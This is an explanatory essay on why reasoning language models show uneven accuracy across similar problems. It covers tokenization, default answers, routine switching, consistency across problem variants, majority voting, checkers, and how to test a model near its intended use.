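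The simplest check is to record how many replies hit the length limit in each cell. Raising the limit is a better test than scoring only the finished replies, which would leave out the problems that took longest and are probably the hardest.

### Hard regions between easy ones

Problems that look alike can differ greatly in difficulty. The standard example is 3-SAT, which works like 2-SAT but has three parts in every condition, such as "x is false or y is true or z is true". A condition fails for only one of the eight combinations of its three variables, so a random choice of values satisfies it with a probability of 7/8. With n variables and m random conditions, the average number of solutions is therefore

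2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

which *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (2026) uses to explain why some of these problems are so much harder than others. With ten variables, the average is about 71 solutions for 20 conditions, 3 for 43 conditions and 0.02 for 80. When solutions are plentiful, a solver soon finds one. When there are far too many conditions, contradictions turn up early. In between, the solver may have to try a great many combinations. In large random problems the change is abrupt and comes at about 4.27 conditions per variable, where half of the lists have a solution. Difficulty therefore rises and then falls again as the list grows longer.

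In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) gave models about 5,000 such lists with up to ten variables. In one version, each variable is a dish, each condition is one person's likes and dislikes, and the model has to choose dishes that satisfy everyone. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did well at both ends of the range, but their accuracy fell to around 10% in the middle. DeepSeek-R1 also did worse in the middle, but was still more accurate there than the other models were on the easy lists. The other models were more accurate when a larger share of all combinations were solutions, as random guessing would be. R1's accuracy hardly depended on that share.

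So accuracy can fall and recover without any template, but 3-SAT is a poor explanation for a checkerboard. With ten variables, one extra condition changes the ratio of conditions to variables by only 0.1, so neighbouring cells are about equally hard, and accuracy falls and recovers only once, over a wide range of ratios.

The team also read some of the chains of thought. R1 searched through the possibilities and went back when it reached a contradiction, whereas GPT-4o fixed one value after another and never went back. R1's failures included overlooking one of 48 conditions and stopping before it had tried every option, which are mistakes in carrying out a general procedure.

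### Default answers

Models may achieve high accuracy on long lists by replying "no solution" to anything long. This would score well because nearly all of those lists have no solution. Hazra and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, found the opposite habit when they tested 12 models on lists with 75 variables. Most called nearly every list solvable, so their accuracy was close to 100% at 3.5 conditions per variable, where that is correct, and fell towards zero at 5 and above, where it is wrong. The accuracy of GPT-5 and o1 fell less.

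To control for default answers, the team took unsolvable lists and made each one solvable with a single edit. A model earned credit only if it judged both versions correctly. A model that always says "solvable" judges half the lists correctly but gets no pair right. With 25 variables, GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right. Models without reasoning training typically got less than 20%, below the 25% expected from coin flips. GPT-5 fell to 35% at 50 variables, but only about a fifth of its runs finished in time, so that figure is hard to interpret.

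A default answer can even make accuracy alternate with depth. One of the operators in the study by Rao and colleagues is IF-THEN, which is false only when its first input is true and its second is false. If the inputs are random, the right answer is "true" in 75% of problems at depth 1, 62.5% at depth 2, 68.8% at depth 3 and 65.6% at depth 4. A model that always answered "true" would get those scores, so its accuracy would fall, rise and fall again as depth increased. These swings are small, but a less balanced set of problems could produce large ones. The proportion of each answer should therefore be the same in every cell of a grid.

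### How models split long numbers

Two problems can be equally hard for a person but not for a language model, because the model takes in numbers as tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split a number into groups of three digits, starting from the left. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, showed what this does to addition:

| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830·208·0 | 8,302,080 |
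| Second number | 352·945·6 | 3,529,456 |
| Sum | 118·315·36 | 11,831,536 |
| GPT-3.5's accuracy on such problems | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4's accuracy on such problems | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Without commas, the first group of digits in each number being added ends at the ten-thousands place, but the first group in the sum ends at the hundred-thousands place. Commas make the groups line up. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well. Extra tokens that left the grouping unchanged did not help, so the gain didn't come from the additional computation that more tokens allow.

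GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time when the sum had more digits than either of the numbers added. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth digit wrong. The number of carries had no clear effect, although more carries make addition harder for people.

Those models date from 2023, but newer ones show a related pattern. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models on adding two random numbers of equal length, with 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. The models were asked to reply with just the answer. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate at lengths divisible by three, particularly for longer numbers. A 30-digit number splits into ten full groups of three, while numbers with 31 or 32 digits end in a shorter group.

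GPT-5's most common mistake was to misalign the numbers when adding them. For example, an answer to 555555 + 123456 that begins 567900 matches the leading digits of 5555550 + 123456. These misalignments also followed a three-digit pattern in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which group digits in the same way. The pattern did not appear in the Gemini 2.5 models or Gemma 3, which process digits one at a time. But these models made more misalignment errors overall, so grouping digits explains the pattern but doesn't necessarily make addition worse.

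This is the most regular unevenness in any of the experiments here. Both numbers always had the same length, so the results cover only the diagonal of a grid of length pairs. A comparison of odd and even lengths would have missed the pattern, because multiples of three alternate between odd and even.

The digit-grouping and template explanations could both be true. If a model lines up digit groups from the left, it is following a template that works only when the groups happen to match. Digit grouping would then explain where the template came from. GPT-5 also got some answers right at the unfavourable lengths, so lining up groups from the left would be a tendency rather than a fixed rule.

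Other errors in the same experiment fit a model that follows a general procedure but sometimes slips. Claude Opus 4.1's errors were mostly in carrying. It either carried when a column added up to 9 or didn't carry when a column added up to 10. Each such column had roughly the same chance of going wrong, so accuracy declines smoothly with length.

Separating the digits is an easy test, but the new format can itself affect accuracy. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), some newer models did as well or better with correctly formatted numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model in that study that processes numbers one digit at a time, did consistently worse with them. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that writing the answer with spaced digits in a counting task raised the limit of reliable counting for some models and lowered it for others.

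Number splitting also can't explain why Qwen 2.5-32B counted even-length lists so much better than odd-length ones. The lists had 10 to 15 items, so every answer had two digits, and Qwen models split numbers into single digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

### Different routines in neighbouring cells

A model may also solve neighbouring problems in different ways. In the study by Rao and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped sharply at depth 2 and then recovered. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with 50 problems per cell. The last column is calculated from the operator's definition.

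| Operator | Returns "true" when | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Share of depth-2 answers that are "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | both inputs are true | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12.5 |
| XOR | exactly one is true | 100 | 62 | 92 | 98 | 50 |
| TARN | neither is true | 100 | 36 | 98 | 98 | 37.5 |
| DREM | both are the same | 100 | 54 | 98 | 100 | 50 |
| QUEX | the first is true or the second is false | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |

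Difficulty can't explain why accuracy dips at depth 2, because depth 2 takes fewer steps than depth 3. The prompt told the model to answer with only "true" or "false". GPT-4o mostly did so on TARN at depth 2, where its replies averaged 5 tokens, but at depth 3 its replies averaged 321 tokens despite the instruction. Its short answers were about as accurate as always answering "true", scoring 36% on TARN against 37.5% for that fixed guess, and 90% on QUEX against 87.5%.

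GPT-4o's accuracy on 30 TARN problems at depth 2 rose from 33% to 100% when it was told to show its work. The model had a routine that worked at both depths, but it used the routine at only one of them without that instruction.

In another test, Rao and colleagues gave GPT-4o a form to fill in, with a line for looking up each step in the operator's definition, and accuracy on TARN rose by 62 points. Simply asking for the steps had also worked, so the model must already have had the procedure. Without that result, the gain from the form would have suggested that the procedure was missing, so any test that supplies a procedure should also include the simpler control of asking for the steps.

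Both routines can occur within a single cell. Llama 3.1 70B solved only 40% of the QUEX problems at depth 9. Its wrong replies averaged 2 tokens, while its right ones averaged 340. The right answer at that depth is almost always "true", so answering "true" every time would have scored much higher. Rao and colleagues attribute Llama's trouble to the unfamiliar logic, but the short replies suggest it often didn't try to work through the problem.

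#### The first word of the chain

The first word of a chain can change how a model reasons. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) forced small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to begin their chains with particular words. The models tended to check their work and revisit earlier steps after "Okay" or "Alright", whereas they tended to work straight through after openings such as "To". Accuracy varied by up to 20% and reply length by a factor of up to 5.8, depending on the opening.

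One problem asks for 66 + 50 in base 7. The 8-billion-parameter model normally began with "First", worked through the columns once, mishandled a carry and answered 116. When it had to begin with "Okay", it converted the numbers to base 10, checked the result and got the correct answer, 146 (48 + 35 = 83 = 49 + 28 + 6). Longer chains weren't always better. The smallest model named Athens as the capital of Greece when its response began with "The", but answered Thessaloniki after a long, confused chain that began with "Okay".

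Nguyen and colleagues trace this to the training data, which mixed direct solutions from DeepSeek-V3 with R1's longer ones. If nothing in a problem indicates which style should follow, a model may learn to choose based on irrelevant details. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to solve chains of equations in which the first step was a choice between two branches. Reordering the equations alone could make a model choose a different branch. As training went on, the models also became less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. That decline did not occur when the training solutions included a sentence explaining the choice of branch.

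*Beyond the Opening* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the first token of a chain of thought but kept the rest of the chain so far. This changed the model's next-token predictions mainly at a few positions, some of them well into the chain.

This could produce uneven accuracy if changing a 5 to a 6 in the problem also changed the most likely opening. Neighbouring cells would then get different routines, both valid but one more prone to mistakes. The obvious test is to force the same opening in every cell. For answers without a chain of thought, *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) writes the start of the answer for the model and also limits it to 16 more tokens. Under those conditions GPT-4o couldn't have switched to a long chain at depth 3. Nobody seems to have measured how opening words change across a grid. These experiments on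 openings also used small models, so the effect on the leading models of 2026 is unknown.

### Fractal basins in models that don't write their steps

Chaotic dynamics might be a deeper reason why similar problems lead to different results, but the experiments in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used models that did not write chains of thought. The paper studied four kinds of model: the Tiny Recursive Model, Equilibrium Reasoners, Fixed Point Reasoning Models and Parcae. These models repeatedly updated a hidden list of numbers until it settled on an answer.

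The team kept each puzzle the same and varied only the starting numbers. On hard puzzles, such as difficult Sudokus, a tiny change in these numbers could increase the number of updates by orders of magnitude. A map of starting points, coloured by the time each one took, had fractal boundaries, so zooming in kept revealing finer detail. The slow runs spent a long time near almost-correct answers, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a maze route with a dead end.

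For these maps, the researchers kept the problem fixed, varied the starting point, and mainly measured how long the model took. The maps therefore don't show uneven accuracy, though they may resemble it. On the puzzles they mapped, different starting points eventually led to the same solution. A cap on the number of updates could turn slow runs into failures, but those failures would depend on the individual puzzle and starting point, so within a grid they would probably look like noise rather than a checkerboard.

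Lai and colleagues describe chain-of-thought models in the same mathematical terms but didn't test any. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that other researchers have applied tools from dynamical systems to written chains, for instance to measure how often a chain returns to an earlier state. None of this shows that written reasoning has fractal boundaries, let alone that they cause uneven accuracy.

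### Correct steps followed by a wrong answer

A model may use the same routine in two cells, and the routine may be valid in both. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 96% of the ZENT problems at depth 6, 80% at depth 7 and 100% at depth 8. At depth 7 it made 31 errors across four operators. In every one, the chain of thought was correct and its last step came out as "true", but the model answered "false". When the researchers showed Claude these chains in new conversations and asked for the value of the last step, it got all 31 right.

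The dip returned on a fresh set of problems, with 34 errors of the same kind, but individual errors were less stable. When the team reran the original 31 problems at temperature zero, only 46% failed in the same way again. Rao and colleagues speculate that chains first become too long for Claude to extract the answer reliably at depth 7, and that the model becomes more careful at depth 8, but they have no direct evidence for this.

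Giving Claude the form with a line for each step reduced the errors from 34 to 0 in 300 problems. The steps had already been right, so the form can't have worked by supplying a missing procedure.

Wrong answers can also match a template that the model didn't use. All 14 of Claude's errors on DREM at depth 2 matched what the operator AND would have given, and Rao and colleagues conclude that the model had substituted a familiar operator. But with three random inputs, an AND chain is false seven times out of eight, so a model that fell back on "false" would usually match it too. True-or-false answers contain too little information to identify a routine. Long answers, such as a list of moves or a 30-digit sum, are much better evidence.

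### Six tests and their predicted results

The table shows what each explanation predicts will happen to a gap in accuracy between two neighbouring cells. The entries under "Read the chains" instead describe what researchers should find.

| Cause of the gap | Raise the token limit | Separate the digits | Supply the right procedure | Fix the opening words | Read the chains | Train on the weak cells |
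|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains cut off | Closes | Stays | Stays or widens | May narrow | Sound but unfinished | May narrow |
| Harder problems | May narrow | Stays | May narrow | Stays | Sound method, longer search | Narrows slowly |
| Number splitting | Stays | Closes | May narrow | Stays | Digits out of line | May narrow |
| Different routines | Stays | Stays | Closes | Often closes | Methods differ between cells | May close |
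| Wrong answer after correct steps | Stays | Stays | May close | Unclear | Correct until the final answer | May close |
| Template | Stays | Stays, unless it depends on the grouping | Closes | Usually stays | Same method, valid in one cell | Closes |

Supplying the procedure is not a decisive test, because it can close the gap for three different reasons. Reading the chains separates the explanations best, provided that the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. Training on the weak cells is the least informative test, because it could raise accuracy under nearly any explanation. Training on half of the weak cells and testing on the other half would be more useful. If accuracy also improved on the untrained half, the model would have learned something that applies beyond the cells it was trained on.

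Researchers have run all six tests in some form:

| Test | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the token limit | GPT-4o on ZENT (Rao and colleagues) | A gap of 54 points disappeared |
| Separate the digits | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on addition (Singh and Strouse) | Most errors disappeared |
| Supply the right procedure | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on logical operators (Rao and colleagues) | Large gains at depth 2 for GPT-4o, no errors at depth 7 for Claude |
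| Supply the right procedure | Reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping (Shojaee and colleagues) | Failures came at similar points |
| Fix the opening words | Small distilled models on mathematics (Nguyen and colleagues) | Accuracy and length changed, but there was no grid |
| Read the chains | DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o on 3-SAT (Hazra and colleagues) | R1 went back after contradictions and GPT-4o did not |
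| Train on the weak cells | Small models on letter puzzles (Zhao and colleagues) | The models learned the new task from very few examples |

No published study appears to have run all six tests on the same uneven grid. The three-digit pattern in GPT-5's addition would be a good place to start because it is regular, it comes from a fairly recent model, and adding commas to the same problems would directly test the leading explanation. The Alice problems would suit the other tests because their numbers have only one digit and their solutions are too short to hit a sensible token limit.

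## What uneven accuracy means for the reliability of reasoning models

Someone who uses a reasoning model at work usually can't find out why its accuracy is uneven. They want to know whether it will be right on their own problems, and an average accuracy figure doesn't answer that. Three quantities often go by the name of reliability:

- average accuracy, the share of all answers that are right
- consistency on one repeated problem, the chance that the model gets the same problem right several times in a row
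- consistency across close variants, the chance that it gets every variant of a problem right

The table shows three hypothetical models tested on families of four variants. All three have an average accuracy of 75%.

| Where the model goes wrong | One problem right four times in a row | All four variants right, one try each |
|---|---|---|
| Slips at random on a quarter of its answers | 32% | 32% |
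| Always fails one variant in every family | 75% | 0% |
| Always fails every variant in a quarter of the families | 75% | 75% |

A template that fails at one setting in four would produce the 0%. A model using this template never solves a whole family, but it scores as well on the other two measures as a model that solves three families in four. Higher accuracy narrows the range, but a model with 97% average accuracy could still get all four variants right in anywhere from 88% to 97% of families.

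### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study published in November, provides the best recent measurements of consistency across variants. It has 544 short problems in 136 families of four. One problem asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The other three problems in its family change surface details, such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of the picture. The answer may change, but the task and its difficulty are supposed to stay the same. The team tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic without tools.

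The family score is stricter than it first appears. Each model attempted every problem six times. If c of the six answers were right, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four items from c. This gives 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. The family score multiplies the results for the four problems, so it estimates the chance of 16 right answers in a row. A single wrong answer among a family's 24 attempts cuts its score to a third.

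The table gives results in percent for the top five models and three others, at the highest reasoning effort tested.

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries right | All four tries right | Family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
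| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The top five models score 96% to 98% on a single try but average only 85.8% on whole families. Random slips would cause a much larger drop. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 answers in a family right only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. If a model instead always failed the same 3% of problems, scattered at random among the families, and always solved the rest, repeated attempts would make no difference, and it would solve 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the families. The measured average is close to this second figure, so the best models mostly fail the same problems repeatedly.

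GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case of consistent errors, because four tries instead of one raise its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Flash-Lite gains 15 points from the extra tries, which suggests that many of its errors are occasional slips. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family scores comes from problems that a model failed all six times, and the rest comes from problems it sometimes solved.

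#### One bad variant in a good family

Failing one problem hardly predicts whether a model will fail the other three in the same family. If failures on the four problems were unrelated, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score would be 0.938⁴ = 77.4%, close to its actual score of 80.5%. Among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong answer, the model gave wrong answers to only one problem and solved the other three on all six attempts.

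The uneven accuracy looks like brittleness, but the models also tend to fail the same variant. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same problem. Of the 108 answers to that problem, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 of the 324 answers to the other three. A fault peculiar to one model's training can't easily explain that. The variant may be harder, and the study can't rule this out because its human volunteers only tried the first problem in each family. For the top 12 models, the variants were on average about as hard as the originals, but that average is little evidence of how hard any particular variant is.

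Getting one answer right in a family of problems doesn't show that a model can solve every variant. A model with a template that works on three variants and fails on the fourth would still get at least one answer right every time. Kelly and colleagues are therefore too generous when they conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, based on nearly all of them getting at least one of 16 answers right in practically every family. GPT-6.2 Astra almost never solved about 11 of the 544 problems, and its success on other variants of them doesn't show that it had the ability to solve these.

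#### Are people more reliable?

People made more mistakes than the best models. Four volunteers tried each family's opening problem with pen and paper, and the team kept only families where at least three of them solved it. Even after this selection, 90.8% of their answers were right, and the reviewer attributed every wrong answer to human error. Nobody measured a family score for people, but if their errors were independent, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time, though people can often correct an error on a second look.

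The exam also makes models look worse than they would in everyday use. It includes only problems that at least one model in a test panel had failed. Of the 18 models in the results, 16 came out after the problems were written, so the problems weren't chosen because these models failed them, but they may fail on the same kinds of problems as their predecessors. Refusals also count as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's family score by 4.4 points.

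### Errors in seeing and errors in reasoning

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). These shares are approximate because an AI judge, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned the causes from one failed answer per model and problem. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause 84% of the time. Since 58% of the problems include an image, wrong answers were at least about twice as common on those problems as on the rest.

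A model that sees five mugs where there are four can reason perfectly from that count and still get the wrong answer. The overall family scores are therefore poor evidence about whether chains of thought are brittle. The effect of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering, also supports this. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort cut its family score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks.

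Text-only problems are a better test of written reasoning. The top nine models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families, compared with 64% to 89% on families with images. On the 40 families of mathematical and symbolic tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon all scored at least 97.5%, equivalent to missing about one family. These scores are evidence that the leading models of late 2026 can carry out short written procedures reliably. But the tasks are short, and four variants can't reveal a pattern that depends on length.

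Some of the remaining errors concern reasoning. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. So at least some 2026 models still make the mistake that earlier models made on the unpuzzles, even with reasoning switched on. The 8% figure pools all 18 models, so it doesn't show how often the best ones do this.

Another 132 failures, counted by model and problem, were mistakes in simple text procedures. The smallest models made 111 of them. In 42 of the 132, the model derived the right result but then wrote a different final answer, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with logical operators.

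### Voting among repeated answers

A common way to make a model more reliable is to ask the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. Suppose that a model's accuracy is 90% in half of the cells and 30% in the other half, for an average of 60%. It answers each problem five times, independently, and at least three answers must be right for the vote to succeed. With accuracy p on each answer, the chance of that is

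10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Suppose a model is 90% accurate in half the cells of a checkerboard and 30% accurate in the other half. A majority vote over five independent answers raises accuracy in the strong cells to about 99% and lowers it in the weak cells to about 16%. The average falls from 60% to about 58%, and the gap between neighbouring cells widens from 60 points to 83. The same vote would raise accuracy to 68% for a model with 60% accuracy in every cell, so voting can help one model and harm another with the same average.

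The right answer needs three of the five votes only if the wrong answers agree with each other. Random slips usually produce different wrong answers, at least when the answer is a number or a list of moves. If no two wrong answers matched, two right answers would be enough to win, and voting would raise accuracy in the weak cells from 30% to 47%. But a wrong routine gives the same wrong answer each time, so repetition doesn't correct it and it can win the vote. Agreement among five answers is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

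The exam results limit what voting could achieve, since even a perfect judge picking the best of four answers from GPT-6.2 Astra would gain only 0.1 points over a single answer. Rewording the question between attempts, without changing its answer, may work better because models often fail one variant of a question and solve the others. This is a guess, as the exam didn't test it, and rewording can't help if every version leads the model to the same wrong routine.

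### Errors inside the chain of thought

An error in a chain of thought does less harm if the model corrects it before answering. Von Recum and colleagues found that models usually recovered from edits to their chains, but they tested only problems that all the models could already solve. The models may recover less often on problems where their accuracy is low.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, found that small models recovered much less well. They gave 13 models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3B to GPT-5.2, the beginning of a GSM8K solution with one of five kinds of change and asked them to finish it. The solutions came from the answer key, not from the models' own chains of thought. The researchers tested each kind of change on 100 problems.

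| Change | Example | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 9 × 4 = 15 | 50% to 60% in small models, far less in large ones |
| Different unit | 8 × 30 minutes = 14,400 seconds | Over 5% even in mid-sized models |
| False claim attributed to the problem's author | The author "thinks" that three quarters of 4,000 is −8,528 | About 10% in small models |
| Missing steps | The solution skips to "Therefore, the answer is" | About 10% in small models |
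| Irrelevant remarks | Someone's year of birth and favourite number | 0% to 6%, even in the smallest models |

In the first example, Mona joins nine groups, each with four other players, and meets three of those players twice. She therefore meets 36 − 3 = 33 different players. A model that continues from 15 instead of 36 without checking answers 15 − 3 = 12.

The change of unit is more interesting because it introduces no error. The problem asks for hours, and 14,400 seconds is 4 hours. A model that expects minutes and divides by 60 would answer 240. Losing accuracy here fits the definition of brittleness well, although a 5-point loss on 100 problems is close to what chance could produce. The small effect of irrelevant remarks is less reassuring than it looks, because the altered text in the published example still contains the full correct solution and answer.

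The two experiments can't show why recovery differed so much, because one tested reasoning models continuing their own chains on problems they could solve, and the other tested a mixture of models continuing text they hadn't written. Model size clearly matters in the second experiment, and training models to write long chains with checks probably matters too.

A model can recover from an error only if it can detect it. If the chain gets 9 × 4 wrong, the model can recompute the product and find the mistake. But a chain based on a miscounted picture or an unsuitable routine may contain no contradiction, so checking each step would not reveal the error.

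### Handing steps to a program

Slips accumulate over long chains, and a computer program can avoid them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies when a model should hand over the work to a program. Its main test uses puzzles in which a solver must turn one arrangement of items into another with a fixed set of moves. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of moves that solves it. GPT-4o, one of twelve models tested, solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. The "deterministic horizon", the depth at which accuracy drops below 50%, lay between 19 and 31.

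The explanation they propose is that the chance of an error grows with each step:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

Here ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ measures how fast it grows, and L is the number of steps over which the model can keep track of earlier results. The chance of finishing m steps without an error is then at most

exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/(2L))

With the team's parameters, the error rate per step starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. The formula then gives an accuracy of 77% at 10 steps, 50% at 22, 34% at 30 and 10% at 50. This matches GPT-4o's results partly because the team estimated the parameters from similar accuracy curves. A constant error rate that gives 78% accuracy at 10 steps would give 47% at 30 and 29% at 50, well above the measured values.

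The rising error rate is consistent with the Tower of Hanoi results, but it may have a simpler cause. The solver has to find the moves as well as carry them out, and deeper puzzles require more searching. Giving the solver the moves and asking only for the final arrangement would separate errors in finding moves from errors in carrying them out.

Models that could run programs or other exact solvers reached 76% to 94% accuracy on these puzzles, compared with 17% to 42% for chain of thought alone. Training a model on solutions of the best length added only 0.9 points, and prompts that encouraged longer reasoning added 0.8. Guo, Wu and Yiu go too far in taking these small gains as evidence of a ceiling in the design of language models, because one unsuccessful training method doesn't show that all others would fail. The models tested include old ones such as GPT-4o, so the horizon of 19 to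 31 steps is probably out of date.

The case for delegation doesn't depend on that number, because a program's thousandth step is as reliable as its first. Delegating to a program makes sense whenever a task has many exact steps and the model can state the procedure. The researchers don't expect the same benefit for short school problems, which need few steps, or for open-ended writing, where many answers are acceptable.

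Running a routine as code removes errors in carrying it out, but it can't turn a template into a general procedure. The Tower of Hanoi template would fail in the same cells if it ran as a program. The model still has to supply a routine that is right for the problem, so the user has to test the program at several sizes and targets.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Models of the same generation have also produced some of the most impressive results in the history of mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention two at the start of their study. One is OpenAI's formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it in November 2026. It is written in Lean, a language that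 lets a computer check every step.

Results like these refute the idea that language models can only repeat solutions from their training data, because nobody had solved these problems before. But the results are compatible with very uneven accuracy, because a mathematician can discard any number of failed attempts and keep one valid proof. A user who asks about coffee mugs needs the first answer to be right.

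The voting example shows how much difference a checker makes. The model is again 90% accurate in strong cells and 30% accurate in weak ones, and it gives five independent answers.

| Method | Strong cells | Weak cells | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority of five | 99% | 16% | 58% |
| Five answers and a perfect checker | Over 99.9% | 83% | 92% |

With a checker, a model needs only one right answer in five attempts. Even a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success in 500. If the model uses a wrong routine every time, the checker can't supply the right answer, but it rejects the wrong ones, so the user knows the problem is unsolved, which is much better than having a wrong answer that looks right.

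The checker has to reject nearly every invalid attempt. If one attempt in 100 is valid, and the checker accepts every valid attempt and one in 100 invalid ones, about half of the accepted attempts will be wrong. Lean is close to a perfect checker for proofs, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended conjecture. For a famous conjecture, this is usually far less work than checking the proof.

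Uneven accuracy is easiest to tolerate when answers can be checked easily and exactly, even if the problem is hard. A short program can check a list of Tower of Hanoi moves, so a model that fails at some sizes of the puzzle can still be useful. Counting mugs in a photograph is much easier than proving a theorem, but the obvious way to check the count is to count again. A medical diagnosis may have no reliable check until the patient gets better or worse. Users then have to rely on the model's record on similar problems, which is less informative when accuracy is uneven.

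### Testing near the intended use

A reasoning model is best tested on problems like those it will face in use. For example, a company might want a model to check invoices with 1 to 40 lines. A random sample of 300 invoices from the company's files would be a better test than invoices with 10, 20, 30 and 40 lines, which would miss a weakness at odd line counts. If the model gets all 300 right, the company can be about 95% confident that the model's error rate on such invoices is below 1%.

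A random sample can still miss rare cases. If the invoices are spread evenly over the 40 lengths and the model always fails at one length, the chance that the sample of 300 includes no invoices of that length is about 0.05%. But if the model fails only on a kind of invoice that makes up one in 1,000, the sample will contain none of them 74% of the time. Where such a failure would be expensive, the company should look for those invoices and test them separately. It should also make a few close variants of each one and count how often the model gets every version right.

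Intuition about which problems are easy is a poor guide to which cases need testing. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, people were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Some of the models' lowest scores were on counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Across 19 kinds of problem, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Testers who skip cases that seem easy could therefore miss the ones where a model is most likely to fail.

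The test also has to use the same model and settings as the finished product. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's family score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%, while Gemini 4 Neon's stayed about the same. A company that tests at high effort and then lowers it to save money may be using a much less reliable system than the one it approved.

A model with a weak setting may still be usable. If it fails on invoices in two currencies, a company can send those to a program or a person and use the model for the rest. Asking customers to try again would not help much, because the same invoice would probably fail again. An average error rate of 3% could mean that every customer has an occasional problem, or that 3% of customers can never use the service.
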